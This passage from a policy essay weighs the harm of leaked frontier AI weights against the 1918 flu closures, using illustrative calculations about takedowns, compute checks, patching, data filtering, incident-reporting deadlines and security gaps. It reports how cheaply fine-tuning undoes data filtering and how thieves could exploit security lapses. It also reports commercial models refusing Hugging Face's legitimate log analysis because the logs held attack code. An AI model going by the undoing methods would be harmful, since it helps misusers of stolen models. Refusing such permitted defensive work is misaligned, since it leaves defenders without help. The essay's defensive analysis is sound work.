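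### Do leaks only bring forward the inevitable?

Lambert argued in early October 2026 that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought the release would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new kind of risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

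Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. If attackers and defenders get capable models at the same time, getting them earlier might not favour either side.

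Some expected worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Their best argument is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard against every method. Zhang also says that early polls of experts lean towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

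GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weaker evidence for Lambert's position than it looks, because defenders had already had about five months to make repairs with Mythos when GLM-5.3 came out. A leak in April would have given them almost no time. The month could have been quiet because leaks do little harm or because the preparation worked. Later in October, companies disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert wrote at the end of the month that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures suggest that much of the repair work was still unfinished six months after Mythos appeared. They don't show that an earlier leak would have been a disaster, because a flaw can be disclosed without having been used in a successful attack.

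Much of the disagreement is about whether monthly harm would rise or fall over time. The next table again starts with 50 groups that each do $1 million of damage a month, and gives the share of three years' harm that the leak adds. In the third column, the number of groups doubles every six months, for instance because costs fall. In the last column, the number of groups stays the same, but every three months repairs halve the damage each group can do, with or without a leak.

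| Lead time | Steady harm | Misusers double every 6 months | Damage halves every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 1% | 50% |
| 12 months | 33% | 5% | 94% |
| 24 months | 67% | 24% | Over 99% |

If misuse is growing quickly, most of the harm comes later and would happen even without the leak, as Lambert's side expects. If defenders are making fast progress, the first months are the most dangerous, and a leak that gives only three months' lead accounts for half of all the harm. But a leak that accounts for a small share of the harm could still add more damage than one that accounts for almost all of it. With a lead time of 12 months, the added harm is about $1.3 billion if the number of misusers doubles and about $200 million if damage halves.

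The dispute resembles the one about whether the closures of 1918 achieved much beyond delay. No vaccine was on its way in 1918, but software companies can repair a flaw within days or months of learning about it. For hacking, the months before attackers have a similar model therefore matter more than the weeks of closure did for Denver, provided that defenders have the model and use the time. For an ability that nobody is building protection against, the comparison with 1918 is closer, and a few months' delay may achieve little.

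In one respect, delaying a leak is worth more than delaying infections was in 1918. Most people could catch the virus only once, so an infection in October usually meant one fewer in December, but a company that loses money to hackers in May can lose more in December. An early leak therefore adds months of harm, whereas an early reopening in 1918 moved many infections earlier without adding to the total. Victims do gain something like immunity when they repair the flaw that was used against them, but criminals who use a flaw sparingly may keep it secret for a long time.

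Even if the total harm stayed the same, its timing could matter, as it may have in 1918, when hospitals were crowded. The number of people who respond to computer break-ins is also limited, and Lambert cites a report that the October disclosures had already strained them. A leak that packed a year's attacks into three months could leave many victims without help.

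## What can still be done once copies are out

Denver could impose a second round of closures in November 1918, but a developer whose weights have leaked cannot act on every copy at once. The remaining measures limit who gets the model, who can run it, or how much damage people can do with it.

| Measure | What it reduces | Can it start after the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from public hosts | Number of holders | Yes, within hours |
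| Checks by computing providers | Ability to run the model | Yes, if providers are ready |
| Faster repair of software | Damage done | Yes, but a head start helps |
| Filtering of training data | Damage done | No |
| Security for the weights | Chance of a leak | No |

### Removal from public hosts

In the Bass model, a takedown removes the public source of the file. A quick takedown greatly reduces the number of holders if nobody passes the file on, but only delays the spread if people do.

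Hosting companies can do more if they also catch new postings. Suppose people share the file only through hosting sites, and each posting leads to one new posting a day while it is up. If hosts remove every posting within 12 hours, each leads to at most half a new posting on average, and the chain dies out. If they take two days, the postings multiply. Meta's takedown requests could not achieve this for LLaMA, because people were sharing it through torrents, which do not depend on a host.

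Removal also affects people who never download the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop offering it as a service, which matters most for a model too large for people to run themselves.

### Checks on who rents computing power

Most holders of a leaked copy who lack their own chips would have to rent them. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks check people who open accounts. Casper and colleagues list these "know-your-customer" checks among the non-technical measures for open-weight models but do not assess them, and no one seems to have measured how well they would work against a leak.

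A check on customers who rent thousands of chips would affect anyone trying to retrain a leaked model or serve it to many users, but it would miss a gang that rents eight B300 chips for $1,300 a day. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would also cover many ordinary businesses, and the provider can't tell from a customer's name which model they intend to run. States and large companies can use chips they already own, which a check on rentals would not cover.

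Suppose 10 of the 50 capable misusers in the earlier calculation own their chips and 40 rent. If checks block half the renters, 30 misusers remain. With a lead time of 12 months, the added harm falls from $600 million to $360 million. Unlike a takedown, the checks also work against a copy its holder has kept secret for a year. But as newer models need fewer chips for the same ability, the threshold for checks would have to keep falling.

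### Repairing software first

Repairing software is the closest equivalent to a vaccine here, because an installed fix works no matter how many copies of the model criminals have. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to help with such repairs. According to Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a research institute, the programme, called Project Glasswing, later distributed a newer model, Mythos 5, to roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic had approved in consultation with the US government.

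In the earlier example with a 12-month lead, repairs halved the damage every three months and the leak added about $200 million of harm. If defenders worked twice as fast, halving the damage every six weeks, the leak would add about $110 million. A developer that discovered a leak could help them speed up by immediately giving many more defenders access to the model. The usual reason for restricting access is to keep the model from attackers, and this reason is much weaker once they have the weights.

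Early access need not increase the risk of a weight leak much, because participants can use the model without receiving the weights.

The main weakness of access programmes such as Glasswing is that organisers have to guess who will need help. Glasswing was meant for cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face was neither. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log entries to analyse. Yadav recounts that the company tried the strongest commercial models it could get, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but they refused because the logs were full of attack code. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords in the logs from reaching another company. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own access programme, but Yadav points out that this does not help the next target. A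 hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta, for example, has no obvious way into Glasswing.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Anyone who has a leaked model can easily remove its safeguards, but restoring knowledge the model never had should be harder. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text they had filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

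The researchers searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version of their filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, which cut 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. In the other version, a small AI classifier decided which of those documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

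The test was a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so O'Brien's team used versions that were harder to guess. On the version that did not show the model a list of answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

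The team then trained the models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models protected by the best methods applied after training. However, they could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied facts. The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions. The test questions measure knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

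Researchers disagree about how much protection data filtering provides. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but think the data may be the obstacle. The biology questions and texts they used belong to a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If so, filtering mainly hinders novices, since a state weapons programme would have the money and the experts.

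Later experiments point in both directions.

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30.
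- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also penalised the model during training for predicting some of them correctly. At about 1 billion weights, undoing this took 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone. But that was still only 2.1 million tokens, roughly the text of fifteen novels.
- Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Even for the largest, with 3 billion weights, restoring the lost ability took no more than about $80 of computing time.
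- *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2, an open biology model trained without certain viruses, still held useful information about them that researchers could extract without retraining it.

Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing offensive hacking, the most important danger in the leaks discussed so far. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science and poorly for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. They report that one attempt was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because attacking software and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

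Developers could instead confine the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that they can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this with biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, and the method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of performance on other topics. A developer could then keep the complete version for trusted users and release one without that part. But a thief would presumably steal the complete version, so the method does less to limit the harm from a leak than from a public release.

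### Reporting deadlines compared with the speed of sharing

Hosts, cloud companies and software firms cannot react to a leak they don't know about. California's law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

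New York's deadline is shorter. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred, and again 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

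Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The table compares these deadlines with the file's spread in the Bass model. As before, 100,000 people want the file, and each holder passes on about one copy a day at first. In the last column, the file also stays on a public site, where 10% of the people without it download it each day.

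| Deadline | Where it applies | Holders by then, from one private copy | Holders by then, with a public file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California and New York, imminent danger | 3 | 15,000 |
| 2 days | EU code, most severe incidents | 7 | 42,000 |
| 72 hours | New York, other incidents | 20 | 70,000 |
| 15 days | California, other incidents; EU code, least severe | 97,000 | Nearly 100,000 |

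If the copies are shared privately, a report after three days could still come in time to limit the spread, but one after 15 days could not. If the file is on a public site, even a report after 24 hours is late. The actual time from leak to report would be longer than these deadlines, because they run from discovery or a similar point. Fireworks AI took about a month after discovering its intruder to announce that anyone had accessed model weights.

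Both state laws count theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government stole a frontier model and used it quietly, the theft alone would not trigger either law's reporting deadline. Any reports that developers do file are exempt from public-records laws. State officials may share them with other parts of government, but neither law requires anyone to warn hosting sites or software companies.

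A prompt warning would be useful even if it came too late to limit the spread. Based on the earlier figures, with damage halving every three months, starting repairs 15 days late would allow about $23 million of extra damage, compared with about $5 million for a three-day delay.

Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state rules may change soon, because a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

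Specialists also see a need for faster warnings. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance, after a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. (Several of the authors work for companies that sell security services, which they disclose.)

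### Early, sustained and layered protection

Markel's team concluded from 1918 that cities should act early, keep their measures in place and combine several of them. All three steps also apply to weight security, though for somewhat different reasons.

Acting early is even better advice for model weights than for influenza. A city gained little by closing too soon for a few weeks, but a developer gains a good deal by protecting a model for six months, even if the model is then stolen, because open-weight models have had that time to catch up. Once they have caught up, the developer no longer needs to sustain that protection, although by then it will have a newer model to protect.

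How much a lapse in security matters depends on who is trying to get in. RAND has described five security levels for model weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Each level describes a system that works as intended, but a developer may have to choose between a moderate level it can maintain every day and a higher one that staff sometimes switch off.

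Suppose a criminal group succeeds in a theft once every 20 years on average under moderate protection, while a state succeeds once a year. Strong protection makes both ten times rarer. While protection is down, the chance of a theft is 5% a day, as in the earlier example. These are the resulting chances of at least one theft in a year.

| Protection | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, never interrupted | 5% | 63% |
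| Strong, never interrupted | 0.5% | 10% |
| Strong, with a week of gaps in total | 30% | 36% |

Against criminals, uninterrupted moderate protection is much better than strong protection with a week of gaps. Less than one day of gaps a year would cancel the stronger system's advantage. Strong protection is still better against a state, despite the gaps, because moderate protection fails so often. But a state that watches for gaps might succeed more quickly. If it has a 20% chance of success per day during a gap, its overall chance against strong protection with gaps rises to 78%, which is worse than with moderate protection. All these rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

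Gaps also last longer if nobody looks for them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and recommend automated monitoring between full audits. If a gap opens at a random time, a yearly inspection finds it after six months on average, and a daily automated check after about 12 hours. If the chance of theft is 5% a day while the gap is open, a theft is almost certain within six months but has a 2.5% chance within 12 hours.

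Layers help because they rarely all fail at once. If each of two independent layers is down for 1% of the year, or about three and a half days, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. A large model takes hours to copy over an ordinary connection, so many gaps would be too short for a thief to finish. The calculation doesn't hold if one mistake disables both layers, for instance because the same password controls them. Two of the ten most important priorities in Gekker and colleagues' ranking would add layers of a different kind, in hardware, by protecting the weights inside secure areas of the chips while the model runs and by building tamper-resistant modules to hold the weights.

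### The costs of these measures

Strict security gets in the way of a developer's own staff. A tight limit on outgoing traffic slows a thief, but it also delays engineers who need to move a model to a new data centre. If such rules slowed research by 10%, a company would lose about five weeks a year, which may seem like a lot when a less careful rival loses no time.

Keeping weights closed also limits outside researchers to whatever access the developer allows. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. For closed models, Brundage and colleagues report that companies usually grant deeper access through individual contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They suggest arrangements such as letting part of an audit team see sensitive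 material only on the company's premises, which would give outsiders a closer look without creating more copies of the weights.

Filtering makes a model less useful to honest users. O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed many harmless documents, and Glarou and Jaggi's models also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to the one the researchers were trying to suppress. A vaccine researcher may need the knowledge that the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material. This would work because the models can use facts supplied in the prompt, but a thief who had the material could also supply it.
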